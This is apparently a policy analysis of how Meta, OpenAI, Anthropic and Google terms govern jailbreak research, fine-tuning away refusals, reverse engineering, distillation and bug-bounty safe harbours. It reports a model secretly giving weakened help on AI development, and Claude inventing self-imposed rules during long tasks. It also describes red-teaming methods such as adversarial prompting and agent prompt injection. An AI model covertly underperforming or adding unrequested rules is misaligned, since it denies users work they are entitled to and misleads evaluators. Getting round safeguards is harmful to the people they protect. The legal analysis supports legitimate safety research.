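The Llama clause doesn't specify whose safety measures it covers. Its reference to functionality "disabled by Meta" suggests that Meta had its own models in mind, but someone who asks Llama 4 to write jailbreaks for Claude is also using it to circumvent safety measures. Meta's policy therefore appears to forbid this, as Anthropic's and Google's policies do for their own models.

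Each licence points to the policy for its own version, so a researcher can avoid the ban by testing Llama 3.1 or an earlier version. However, her results would apply to a model that Meta has since replaced, and older versions are becoming harder to get. Meta no longer offers the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 through its usual download process and directs people to Llama 3.3 instead.

### What may a researcher do with Llama?

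#### Adversarial prompting

The doctoral student could send her 2,000 adversarial prompts to Llama 3.1 without breaking a rule on circumvention, though some of the 140 harmful answers might violate the content rules. With Llama 3.2 or Llama 4, sending the prompts would break the policy. Even the 1,860 prompts that failed would probably be violations, because the ban covers "any action" meant to circumvent a safety measure, whether or not it succeeds.

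She would have only a weak argument that "safety measures" means separate filters and that a refusal trained into the model is just part of how it behaves. Meta says it trained the chat versions of Llama 3.2 to match human preferences for safety, and Klyman notes that many developers use this kind of training to make models less likely to produce output that would violate their use policies. Her 200 plainly worded questions probably wouldn't count as circumvention under either Meta's clause or Anthropic's.

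Another new item in the Llama 3.2 policy bans interacting with outside tools or models "designed to generate unlawful content" or to engage in harmful conduct. If she wrote her test prompts with a model built to produce harmful material, she might break this rule even if Llama refused every prompt.

#### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Meta expressly allows people to modify Llama, but not to intentionally remove a safety measure. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes Llama 4 (trains it further) on medical text and later discovers that the model refuses fewer dangerous requests. The hospital hasn't broken the clause, because it didn't mean to weaken the refusals. Its fine-tuning would be harder to defend under the Chameleon policy, which doesn't require intent.

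A safety researcher who fine-tunes Llama 4 to find out how easily its refusals can be removed breaks the clause, because Meta's wording covers anyone who removes them on purpose, even with good intentions. This is one of the most useful things to test on a downloadable model, since an abuser with the same weights can remove the refusals too.

She may be able to avoid this by training one of the pretrained models Meta also releases on harmful examples. These models haven't had the later training that turns them into chat assistants, so she would have a good argument that she hadn't removed any refusals. But she would learn much less about how durable the chat version's refusals are.

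#### Publishing a modified model

Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned Llama 4 must include the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama". Under the use policy, they must also tell end users about any known dangers and must not facilitate the removal of safety measures.

A researcher who publishes a version that refuses dangerous requests more often can easily meet these conditions. If she publishes a version without refusals so that others can check her results, a prominent warning would satisfy the duty to disclose dangers. She would still be in breach, because she deliberately removed the refusals and shared the resulting model. She would also have to put Meta's brand on it.

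Meta could say that a paper containing working jailbreaks facilitates circumvention, so a paper that reports only failure rates is safer. The researcher could reply that the policy restricts how she uses Llama, and that publishing a paper isn't a use. But this reply doesn't cover the experiments behind the paper, which had already broken the policy.

### Permission and enforcement

Meta invites researchers and academic institutions to email a detailed request if the Llama licence or use policy prohibits what they want to do, and decides case by case. This is better than Anthropic's policy, which gives no address for such requests. But Meta publishes no criteria or deadline, and the invitation is in an FAQ, so a researcher who reads only the licence and use policy won't find it.

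No public case has emerged of Meta ending a Llama licence because someone jailbroke the model or removed its refusals. This is only weak evidence that Meta tolerates such work, because Meta can't observe most violations and could end a licence by private letter.

Meta depends on tips and on what people publish to find violations. The Llama 3.2 policy gives an address for reporting them, so a researcher who publishes her methods is easier to catch than an abuser who keeps quiet. The policy also asks users to report risky output. Since the ban on jailbreaking appeared, a researcher who includes her jailbreak method in such a report is admitting to a breach, and Meta doesn't promise in the policy to overlook it.

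### The Muse models

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as its first closed model, according to Kim's *Meta Ended Llama and Built Muse Spark (Why That Changes Everything)*. People could not download its weights and had to use it on Meta's terms, as they do with ChatGPT or Claude on those companies' terms. In July, Meta renamed its Llama API the Meta Model API and widened the terms to cover its other models, as ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) reports. The Meta AI chatbot is a separate service with its own consumer terms.

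Meta's API terms of 8 July 2026, which ConductAtlas reproduces, forbid users to "circumvent, disable, or evade" content filters and "other technical safeguards applied to the Services". Under that wording, a jailbreaker could argue that a trained refusal is part of the model rather than a safeguard "applied to" the service. On 5 August, Meta added the verbs "violate" and "hack" and extended the ban to "restrictions", which makes that argument harder. Developers must also follow a separate use policy for the API.

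Users are exempt if Meta expressly permits what they are doing. This resembles Anthropic's requirement of prior authorisation, and neither clause includes criteria for granting permission. Users are also exempt where the law prohibits Meta's restrictions, but only "after advance notice to Meta". If Congress passed the kind of safe harbour that Klyman and colleagues wanted, these terms would still require a researcher who relied on it to tell Meta before she started.

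#### Testing and publishing

Meta's API terms allow more ordinary evaluation than OpenAI's usage policy because they don't ban "unsolicited safety testing". The paediatrician could ask her 50 questions about medicine doses and publish the number of dangerous answers. Meta restricts publishing evaluations only when the purpose is to promote a competing product, which could affect a rival company that advertises how much safer its own model is.

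Meta also forbids using computing resources in a way "inconsistent with legitimate end-user application use". A study isn't an end-user application, so Meta could object to a researcher's script that sends thousands of prompts. Objecting to the student's 2,000 prompts on that ground alone would be odd, because a popular app could easily send more in an hour.

Meta also explicitly permits people to use its models to evaluate "your own systems". This helps a company that uses a Muse model to grade its own chatbot's answers, but not an outsider who wants to evaluate Muse. The permission clarifies a restriction on using outputs to train competing models, which is in the same list as a restriction on reverse engineering.

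#### Accounts and monitoring

To use Meta's API, developers need a managed account or a Meta account, which links a person's profiles across Meta's apps. Meta may review their API use with software or human reviewers, and may suspend access "at any time without notice". Google, by contrast, promises notice when it confirms a violation of its usage policy. Meta's API terms cover only access to the API and related services, so they don't by themselves put a researcher's Facebook profile at risk, though a managed account would still be a sensible precaution.

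In its terms, Meta also reserves the right to sue people in the country where they live if they abuse its services or use them in unauthorised ways. Users must cover Meta's costs if their violation of the terms leads someone else to sue the company.

Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments* said that the company didn't train its models on customers' prompts or outputs. Under the August 2026 terms, Meta may train on both when customers use its discounted models, but not when they use its standard ones. It treats free promotional credits as discounted use unless it says otherwise, so if a researcher accepts credits, Meta could train on her test questions.

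Meta also forbids customers to submit anything confidential to the discounted service. A researcher who is keeping a jailbreak secret until Meta fixes it should therefore avoid testing it there, even if Meta has approved her study.

Meta revised the terms again on 2 October, adding an exhibit on "Hosted Platform Access", according to ConductAtlas' *Meta may use Content to provide Services*.

#### The downloadable Muse model

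Meta returned to downloadable models on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which Google had adopted for Gemma 4 four months earlier. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called this licence "clean" and better than the "janky Llama licenses of old". The main improvement for testers is that they can jailbreak the model, fine-tune away its refusals and publish the result without breaching a Meta rule on circumvention.

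Researchers can also get some clues about Meta's hosted models from Muse Glimmer. Meta trained it on Muse Spark's outputs, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2 on tap*. If 7 percent of the student's prompts worked on Glimmer, she would have some reason to suspect a similar weakness in Muse Spark. To confirm it, she would have to send the prompts through Meta's API, which the terms forbid. Constellation Research reported in August that Meta also planned an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, which could solve this problem if it came with the same licence as Glimmer.

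Software downloaded from Meta doesn't always come with this freedom. The August API terms also cover software that customers install on their own machines, including a coding harness, which lets a model work on a programmer's files. Meta forbids customers to modify this software and applies its restrictions however they use it. Testers may attack Muse Glimmer because its licence allows them to, and running it on their own machines only means that Meta doesn't monitor what they do.

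### Does Meta still decide who is acting in good faith?

Meta's security research policy, which is connected to its bug bounty, gave Meta "sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024. The Llama licences have no equivalent because their rules don't depend on good faith. Removing Llama 4's refusals breaks the same rule whether a careful researcher or a criminal does it.

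The August 2026 API terms don't include a good-faith test either, but they do let Meta limit, suspend or terminate anyone's access at its "sole discretion". In 2024, a researcher under the security policy could at least try to persuade Meta that she had acted in good faith, whereas under the API terms Meta could end her access even if she proved it.

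## May a researcher reverse engineer a model or train on its outputs?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta restrict reverse engineering (working out a system's hidden parts from the outside) and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), so a researcher can break their rules without bypassing any safeguards. Most of these restrictions are in the terms of service. All four companies ban reverse engineering of their hosted models in some form. Whether a researcher may train on a model's outputs depends on the company and on what the new model is for.

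| Service | Discovering hidden components | Extracting concealed reasoning | Training on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (terms of 1 January 2026, usage policy of 20 November 2026) | Banned, except where the law forbids such a ban | Banned if done through unauthorised access, reverse engineering or circumvention | Banned for models that compete with OpenAI or are meant to replace its models |
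| OpenAI API (2025 agreement, same usage policy) | Same, with model extraction attacks named | Same | Same, except for private classifiers and OpenAI's own fine-tuning services |
| Claude (2024 consumer terms, usage policy of 12 November 2026) | Banned in the 2024 terms, except where the law forbids such a ban | Probably covered by the ban on bypassing restrictions | Banned for any AI model without prior authorisation |
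| Gemini app (terms of May 2024, probably unchanged) | Banned when the aim is to extract proprietary information, except as the law allows | Probably covered by the same rule | Banned for any machine learning model |
| Gemini API | Banned | Probably covered by the same rule | Banned for competing models |
| Meta's API (2026 terms) | Banned | Probably covered by the same rule | Banned for competing models |
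| Llama 4, downloaded | No ban | No ban | Allowed, but a published model's name must start with "Llama" |
| Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, downloaded | No ban | No ban | Allowed |

### Hidden components

In terms dated 14 March, OpenAI (2023) prohibited reverse engineering and the use of output to develop competing models. It banned circumventing safeguards later. The current consumer terms bar users from trying to "discover the source code or underlying components" of OpenAI's services, including its models, "except to the extent this restriction is prohibited by applicable law".

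That exception means only that OpenAI won't enforce the ban where a law already protects reverse engineering, so it gives researchers no new permission. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same exception, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI EU Terms of Use* points out that it matters more in Europe, where the Software Directive gives people rights to make one program work with another. A student in Paris who wants to know why ChatGPT refuses her questions isn't trying to connect it to another program, so the directive probably wouldn't help her. The exception also wouldn't help anyone accused of jailbreaking, because it applies only to the ban on reverse engineering.

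Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, had a similar ban and exception. Users could not "reverse engineer, disassemble, or otherwise reduce our Services to human-readable form". The phrase comes from ordinary software contracts, where it means turning machine code back into code a programmer can read. It also fairly describes interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms what happens inside a model.

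These clauses rarely stop interpretability work, because most of it requires the model's weights. Outside researchers can't get a hosted model's weights without the company's help or a break-in, so they use downloadable models such as Llama and Gemma. The clauses matter more to someone who infers a model's inner workings from its behaviour. For example, a researcher might give ChatGPT 10,000 sums and use its mistakes to work out how it adds. Read literally, OpenAI's ban might cover this, since a method of addition could count as an underlying component of a model. But OpenAI would have little reason to object, because she isn't copying anything and her findings wouldn't help a competitor much.

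Estimating a model's size is riskier. A researcher might time the answers, or study the scores that some APIs give for likely next words, and calculate roughly how many parameters the model has. Companies often keep this number secret. Google's general terms are the least favourable to her because they target reverse engineering that extracts proprietary information. OpenAI's business terms also ban "model extraction or stealing attacks", wording that dates from the November 2023 version. Estimating a model's size is very different from stealing the model, but a method that recovers some of the actual weights would be hard to defend.

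The clauses apply less clearly to studies of training data. A researcher might ask a model to continue a thousand passages from novels and count how often it reproduces the next paragraph exactly. She is trying to find out what the model was trained on, and training data isn't obviously a component of the service. Google's API terms do cover the underlying data as well as the model. If she used a script, OpenAI could instead invoke the ban in its consumer terms on extracting output automatically.

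A laboratory with a business account also takes on more financial risk. Under the 2025 services agreement, customers who breach OpenAI's restrictions lose their usual protection from claims for indirect losses, including lost profits. The restrictions cover reverse engineering, training competing models and bypassing safety mitigations. In many cases a customer's liability is still capped at a year's payments, but the cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, which might include a planned experiment because it is deliberate.

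### Concealed reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. One reason some companies hide part or all of this text is commercial. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert assumes that reasoning is especially effective for training another model to behave the same way.

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's usage policy has banned attempts to extract "protected reasoning" through unauthorised access, reverse engineering or circumvention of safeguards. OpenAI doesn't define the term, but presumably means the reasoning it hides from users. The ban doesn't repeat the exception for applicable law.

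Safety researchers have good reason to want to read a model's hidden reasoning. If the model explains itself one way to the user and another way in that reasoning, the difference may be evidence of deception, and a researcher needs to see both to check. She could use a downloadable model that shows its full reasoning, or ask OpenAI for access, but she may not trick ChatGPT into revealing its hidden reasoning.

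Asking the model how it reached an answer should be allowed, because an ordinary question uses none of the three forbidden methods. But OpenAI hasn't always made that distinction. PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* reports that some users who only mentioned a "reasoning trace" in 2024 got warnings.

### Training on a model's answers

Suppose a safety researcher collects 5,000 of a large model's answers to dangerous questions, most of them refusals. She fine-tunes a small open model on these answers to see whether it becomes more cautious, publishes the results and deletes the small model.

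OpenAI's consumer terms ban using output to develop models that "compete with OpenAI", which her model doesn't do. Anthropic's usage policy bans using outputs "to train an AI model" without prior authorisation, whatever the model is for, so she would need permission to run the same experiment with Claude. With Gemini, it depends on how she collects the responses, because Google's general terms restrict training any model on them, while its API terms restrict only training competing ones. She could use Meta's API, since a temporary research model shouldn't count as a competitor under its terms. Llama's licence is less restrictive still. Since Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, it has allowed using Llama's output to improve other language models, subject to the naming rule. Meta banned this in earlier versions.

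If she published the small model as a general-purpose chatbot, it might well compete with OpenAI's. People with much less ambitious plans have also found it hard to tell whether their models would compete. In *Fine tuning open source models with outputs from OpenAI's reasoning model*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether a company could train small models on OpenAI's structured outputs and run them on its own machines for privacy. The company didn't plan to sell the models, so it had a good argument that they didn't compete with OpenAI.

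#### The rules of November 2026

That argument is weaker now that OpenAI's new usage policy covers models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own models or services. A company that runs its own model to stop sending data to OpenAI is using a substitute, even if it never sells anything.

OpenAI also greatly expanded what counts as helping to train such a model. Users may not create training data, tasks, scoring guides or practice environments for it. They also may not supply labels, rankings, rewards or corrections, or use OpenAI's models to choose which data to keep. These rules apply "even if you do not train the resulting model", so a university group could break them by preparing data for someone else.

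Many safety studies use a large model as a judge. If a researcher asks an OpenAI model to score a small model's answers and only reports the scores, she is evaluating the small model. If she then uses the scores as rewards to make the small model safer, she is training it on the OpenAI model's output. This is still allowed if the small model is part of a laboratory experiment and nobody will use it as an alternative to ChatGPT. A nonprofit that builds open chatbots for the public has a weaker case, even if it wants the scores only to teach its model to refuse dangerous requests.

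OpenAI makes an exception for some classifiers, which are models that sort data into categories. Its 2025 services agreement lets business customers train classifiers on its outputs, even if the classifiers compete with OpenAI's products, provided the customers don't distribute them or sell access. The new usage policy preserves this exception, which would cover a private tool for detecting jailbreaks. But academics usually want to publish their tools, and a researcher who did so would have to argue that her detector wasn't an alternative to the moderation tools OpenAI offers developers.

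#### Evaluation data that becomes training data

OpenAI permits model evaluation and benchmarking within these limits, which also apply when outputs from an evaluation are "later used or supplied" for prohibited training. It may therefore be unclear whether a researcher who publishes a model's answers so that others can check her work is responsible if a rival company trains on them.

A researcher who publishes a model's outputs so that others can replicate her work probably isn't breaking OpenAI's terms, because the wording covers outputs supplied for training. Her position would be weaker if she advertised the collection as training data or gave it to a company she knew was building a competing chatbot. She could reduce the risk by publishing only scores and a small sample of answers, though this would make her work harder to check.

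#### Does the safety reason fit the rule?

OpenAI says it imposes these restrictions because distillation can "transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". This can happen if someone trains a small model on thousands of a large model's answers about chemistry. The small model may get better at chemistry even if none of those answers is a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. Filters and account monitoring don't transfer at all, because they aren't part of the model's answers.

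But the rule's scope depends on whether the new model could replace OpenAI's, not on whether it is safe. The rule bars a competitor with excellent safeguards from training on OpenAI's outputs, but lets a researcher train an unsafe model on them if it isn't a substitute and breaks no other rule. The ban on training competing models is also more than three years older than this explanation. OpenAI's commercial interest explains the rule's scope better, particularly since the company had publicly accused a Chinese rival, DeepSeek, of training on its models, as reported in ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI’s content*.

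Outsiders should also be able to test the safety claim. The researcher with 5,000 answers is doing roughly that, since she wants to know how much of a large model's caution a small one picks up. OpenAI's rules allow her experiment, while Anthropic's require her to ask Anthropic first.

### The June 2026 dispute over Claude

Anthropic also enforced its ban on developing competing models by limiting what Claude could do. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model. On page 13 of the accompanying 319-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic disclosed that Fable was designed to give weaker help with some kinds of AI development, and that users would not be told when this happened.

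Willison (2026) quoted that passage, which Anthropic has since replaced, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. It concerned requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", such as building systems to train large language models or designing chips to run them. Anthropic said it would limit Claude's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, steering vectors adjust the model's internal activity as it works, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning adds a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

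When Fable's other new safeguards detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, they passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

Anthropic's reasoning resembled the case OpenAI later made against distillation. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without "commensurate safeguards". It adds that using Claude to develop competing models already breached its terms, but a technical limit would also stop people willing to breach them.

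#### What researchers objected to

Most critics objected to the secrecy, though some objected to the limits themselves. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted several of them within a day of the release. Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research, so the limits would widen its lead.

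Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical research that depends on AI. The policy may not have been meant to cover such research, since Anthropic aimed the limits at infrastructure for building large models. But a user couldn't check whether a cancer project had triggered them by mistake. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared that the limits, and especially the secrecy, would obstruct academic research.

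On Interconnects, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its models and called the visible filters consistent, if frustrating. Lambert asked why AI research couldn't have a visible filter too. This was the strongest criticism, because Anthropic had already built visible filters for subjects it considered at least as dangerous.

Anthropic disclosed the restriction in the model's system card, though Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that the documentation didn't mention it. Anyone who read the card carefully would have known that Claude might hold back on AI development, but Anthropic hid whether it was doing so in any particular answer.

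#### What Anthropic changed

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. Willison (2026) reproduces its fuller explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that making them robust takes time. It said invisible safeguards can be narrower, so it could release the model quickly and block few innocent requests.

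Hiding a filter's reaction has a real advantage, because someone who can see it can keep rewording a request until the filter stops reacting. The company may then respond by making the filter broader, and Anthropic told Goldman to expect more false alarms after the change. But hiding the reaction also put honest users at a disadvantage, since they would pay for weakened answers and might build on them.

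Anthropic kept the restriction but revised the system card on 11 June to describe filters that, in its apps, pass a flagged request to an Opus model and notify the user. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, which a program can record. The revised card also confirms that the first version had involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", and that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures.

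### Why hidden limits spoil measurements

A researcher testing a model needs to know which system produced the answers. If a company secretly weakens some answers, a low score could mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the company has switched it off. Repeating the test may not show which, because the same limits may apply every time.

Visible safeguards cause much less trouble. Anthropic reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming tasks, Fable scored 84.3 percent and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88 percent. In 20.9 percent of Fable's trials, Opus 4.8 took over the rest of the task after a safety refusal, so anyone comparing the scores can see a likely reason for the gap. If the handovers had been invisible, an outside tester with access only to Fable would have mistaken 84.3 percent for the model's own score.

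Anthropic estimated the share of traffic affected by the hidden limits at 0.03 percent across all users, but the limits might have affected every question in a test of how well Claude can build training systems. Safety researchers particularly want to measure this ability, because a model that is good at AI research could speed up the development of more dangerous models. The limits could have led them to conclude that Fable was less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it was.

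The doctoral student with 2,000 adversarial prompts would probably have been unaffected, since few of her questions concern AI development. But she also assumes that a refusal or a poor answer reflects the model and the safeguards its maker has disclosed. If a company secretly weakened Claude's answers to suspected jailbreakers, she might find that 2 percent of her jailbreak attempts succeed, while a less conspicuous attacker succeeds 7 percent of the time.

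Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the hidden limits on 10 June. But Anthropic said in a statement that the visible version would arrive "starting this week", so it is unclear when a particular user's requests stopped being affected. Anyone who tested Fable on AI development in its first week would be safest repeating those tests.

The episode also made ordinary faults harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that three technical failures made Claude's answers worse for several weeks in 2025, and that Anthropic said it never reduced quality deliberately. After June 2026, it could no longer say that without qualification. When users complained in November 2026 that Claude was obstructing long machine learning projects, Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained it to sabotage work.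 He blamed some of the trouble on excessive caution, in which Claude invents rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. This explanation is plausible, since Infobae reports that Anthropic had seen the same problem in its internal work. But users couldn't verify it, because a log of visible blocks can't show whether there are hidden ones.

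## What do bug bounties, safe harbours and approved-access programmes protect?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta invite the public to look for security flaws in their products, but they do much less for people who study jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay only approved testers for jailbreaks, and those testers must sign non-disclosure agreements. Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty, and Meta's rules probably have the same effect. The main exception is a promise in OpenAI's security bounty rules that seems to protect jailbreak research by anyone and conflicts with OpenAI's usage policy.

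| Programme | Who may join | Jailbreaks | Protection from lawsuits | Publishing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty (November 2025 rules) | Anyone | No reward, but apparently protected as "model issues research" | Yes | When OpenAI agrees, which it aims to do within 90 days |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Excluded | Not mentioned in the announcement | Not mentioned in the announcement |
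| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Approved applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Not mentioned in the announcement | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic security bounty | Anyone not under US sanctions | Excluded | Yes, if Anthropic decides the tester acted in good faith | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Approved applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biology | No explicit promise, but Anthropic authorises the testing | Non-disclosure agreement |
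| Google AI bounty | Anyone | Excluded | Not mentioned in Google's review of the programme | After reasonable notice |
| Meta bug bounty | Anyone aged 14 or over | Probably excluded | Yes, if Meta decides the tester followed its terms | Under Meta's disclosure policy |

A universal jailbreak is a technique that works on a wide range of dangerous questions, as opposed to a trick that works on one.

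### OpenAI's promise about "model issues"

OpenAI runs its security bounty through Bugcrowd, which hosts such programmes. In the bounty rules as of 14 November 2025, OpenAI promises safe harbour for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy". OpenAI probably added this protection in early 2024, when it extended its safe harbour to model safety research after seeing a draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper.

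OpenAI's bug bounty puts jailbreaks "strictly out of scope", along with getting a model to give dangerous instructions or write malicious code. None of these earns a reward unless it also affects the security of an OpenAI service. OpenAI asks people to report them through a separate feedback form instead. It also says that in very limited cases it may reward academic research on model safety, and gives an email address for papers.

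So OpenAI offers this research protection but usually no money, and the March 2024 letter asked only for protection. Jailbreaking can be "in accordance with" rules that tell testers to "respect out-of-scope systems", because a jailbreak is an out-of-scope finding, not an out-of-scope system. The promise also follows a list of model issues that starts with jailbreaks, and it would protect very little if it didn't cover research on those issues.

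### Does the promise override the usage policy?

OpenAI's usage policy bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards. Its Bugcrowd rules require testers to follow OpenAI's other agreements, but also include the sentence "In case of inconsistency, this policy takes precedence." Both documents were in force in November 2025, two weeks after OpenAI introduced the ban on unsolicited testing.

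If the doctoral student relies on the Bugcrowd rules when she sends ChatGPT her 2,000 adversarial prompts, OpenAI could argue that the two documents are consistent, because a company can forbid something and also promise not to sue over it. On this view, the student has still committed a violation, but the safe harbour limits what OpenAI may do about it.

She answers that OpenAI did more than promise not to sue. Under the Bugcrowd rules, testers are "authorized to perform testing in compliance with this policy". OpenAI can't both authorise and forbid a test, so the documents do conflict and the Bugcrowd rules prevail. It would also be strange to call a test unsolicited when OpenAI has publicly authorised it.

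The student has the better argument, at least about lawsuits. OpenAI says it based its rules on disclose.io, a project that publishes standard terms for these programmes. One disclose.io template, *draft core terms GLOBAL*, waives "on a limited basis" any restriction in the company's usage policy that would interfere with security research. A company can edit the template, but the clause shows that people who write safe harbours foresaw this conflict and meant the safe harbour to take precedence.

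Her account is less protected. OpenAI reserves the right in its usage policy to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or anyone else. An automated system that flags her prompts is unlikely to check the Bugcrowd rules first. She could make a good appeal by citing those rules, but her experiment would stop in the meantime.

OpenAI's current usage policy is a year newer than the November 2025 Bugcrowd rules, so OpenAI could argue that the policy reflects what it now wants. The precedence clause should defeat that argument, but only if OpenAI hasn't removed it. The student should check that both the clause and the promise remain on the day she starts, and save a dated copy. A new sentence in the November 2026 usage policy preserves uses that a customer's agreement expressly permits, but it applies only to the restrictions on training and extracting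 reasoning from models.

She could try to settle this by asking OpenAI first. An OpenAI help page says the company's Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy explains how to "request authorization for testing", but the policy contains no such explanation. It refers researchers to the bounty rules, which authorise testing that complies with them but don't explain how to request permission for other testing.

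A researcher could treat the Bugcrowd rules as a good defence if OpenAI sued her and a good argument if it suspended her account, but the rules don't guarantee that she could finish her study. She would strengthen her position by using only her own accounts and promptly reporting her findings through the feedback form.

Publication is harder to plan. The rules require testers to keep "vulnerability details" confidential until OpenAI's security team releases them, which OpenAI aims to do within 90 days but doesn't guarantee. A failure rate of 7 percent doesn't reveal a working prompt, so it arguably isn't a vulnerability detail. A researcher would still be safer sending OpenAI the paper before publishing it.

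### What does OpenAI pay for?

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened on 25 March 2026, mostly covers AI agents, models that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing the web. OpenAI will pay someone who shows that text planted by an attacker can take over another person's agent and leak that person's data. The attack must work at least half the time. Any account used as the victim must be the researcher's own test account, according to ITPro's report on the launch, *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

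The bounty also covers ways to evade account restrictions, suspensions and bans, but not jailbreaks, which can get a researcher banned.

The bounty also covers model output that reveals proprietary information about reasoning. One obvious way to find such a flaw is to circumvent safeguards, which the usage policy bans. The invitation presumably authorises tests within the bounty's scope, but OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how the bounty relates to the usage policy. A tester should clarify this before starting.

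OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope except in private campaigns. It may also consider a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix, but the student's failure rate has no such fix.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, criticises the 50 percent threshold, arguing that an attack that works only once can still cause substantial damage. OpenAI does need to exclude flukes, but it could do that by asking for more trials. An attack that succeeds in 50 out of 1,000 attempts is clearly not a fluke, and an attacker who can try it on a million people doesn't need a 50 percent success rate.

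OpenAI has paid few safety rewards. DIGIT, a technology news site, found that OpenAI had rewarded two safety flaws in the first few days, at an average of $500, compared with 417 flaws under the older security bounty. The later count in the forum post was six safety rewards, with a recent average of $250, the minimum. The low count could mean that OpenAI's agents are robust, which is the most likely explanation according to the post. It could also mean that few people are looking or that OpenAI interprets its scope narrowly. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it accepts and rejects.

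#### The biology programme

OpenAI gives its clearest permission to jailbreak in its private biology bounties. In the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety without triggering moderation. OpenAI (2026) made a later version permanent on 9 July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted.

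OpenAI has invited an accepted tester to attack the model, so her testing is no longer unsolicited. But the invitation covers only the challenge it has set. If she noticed that her technique also made the model encourage self-harm, she would have no clear permission to investigate further.

### Anthropic's two kinds of bounty

Anthropic began testing a larger jailbreak bounty in August 2024, five months after the letter. At the time, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). The programme was invitation-only, and Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* put the top reward at $15,000. A May 2025 round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for defeating filters that Anthropic had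 not yet released.

Anthropic's current programme is permanent and accepts applications at any time. It pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks that get past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that apply a written list of principles about what content to allow. Accepted testers receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a special version of the latest model and filters, which they may use only for authorised red-teaming. They therefore have the prior authorisation that the usage policy requires. Because they use a separate version, Anthropic can recognise their prompts as tests, which should make a mistaken suspension less likely, though the published rules contain no promise about accounts.

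In return, testers give up most of their right to publish. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they are in it. They need Anthropic's express permission to disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it, or to disclose information about the models they tested. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish whatever testers submit.

The doctoral student could join this programme, rewrite her questions to fit its subject and legitimately measure the failure rate she is studying. She would then need Anthropic's permission to put the number in her thesis, which makes the programme only a little better than a ban for an academic.

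#### Security research at Anthropic

Anthropic's other bounty is open to the public and covers the company's infrastructure and code. The version of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks and harmful content. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models".

Both documents still welcome reports of jailbreaks and give an address for them. This invitation doesn't authorise people to look for jailbreaks, so someone who emails a working one could be providing evidence of her own violation. Anthropic is unlikely to punish people for sending what it asked for, but it hasn't promised not to.

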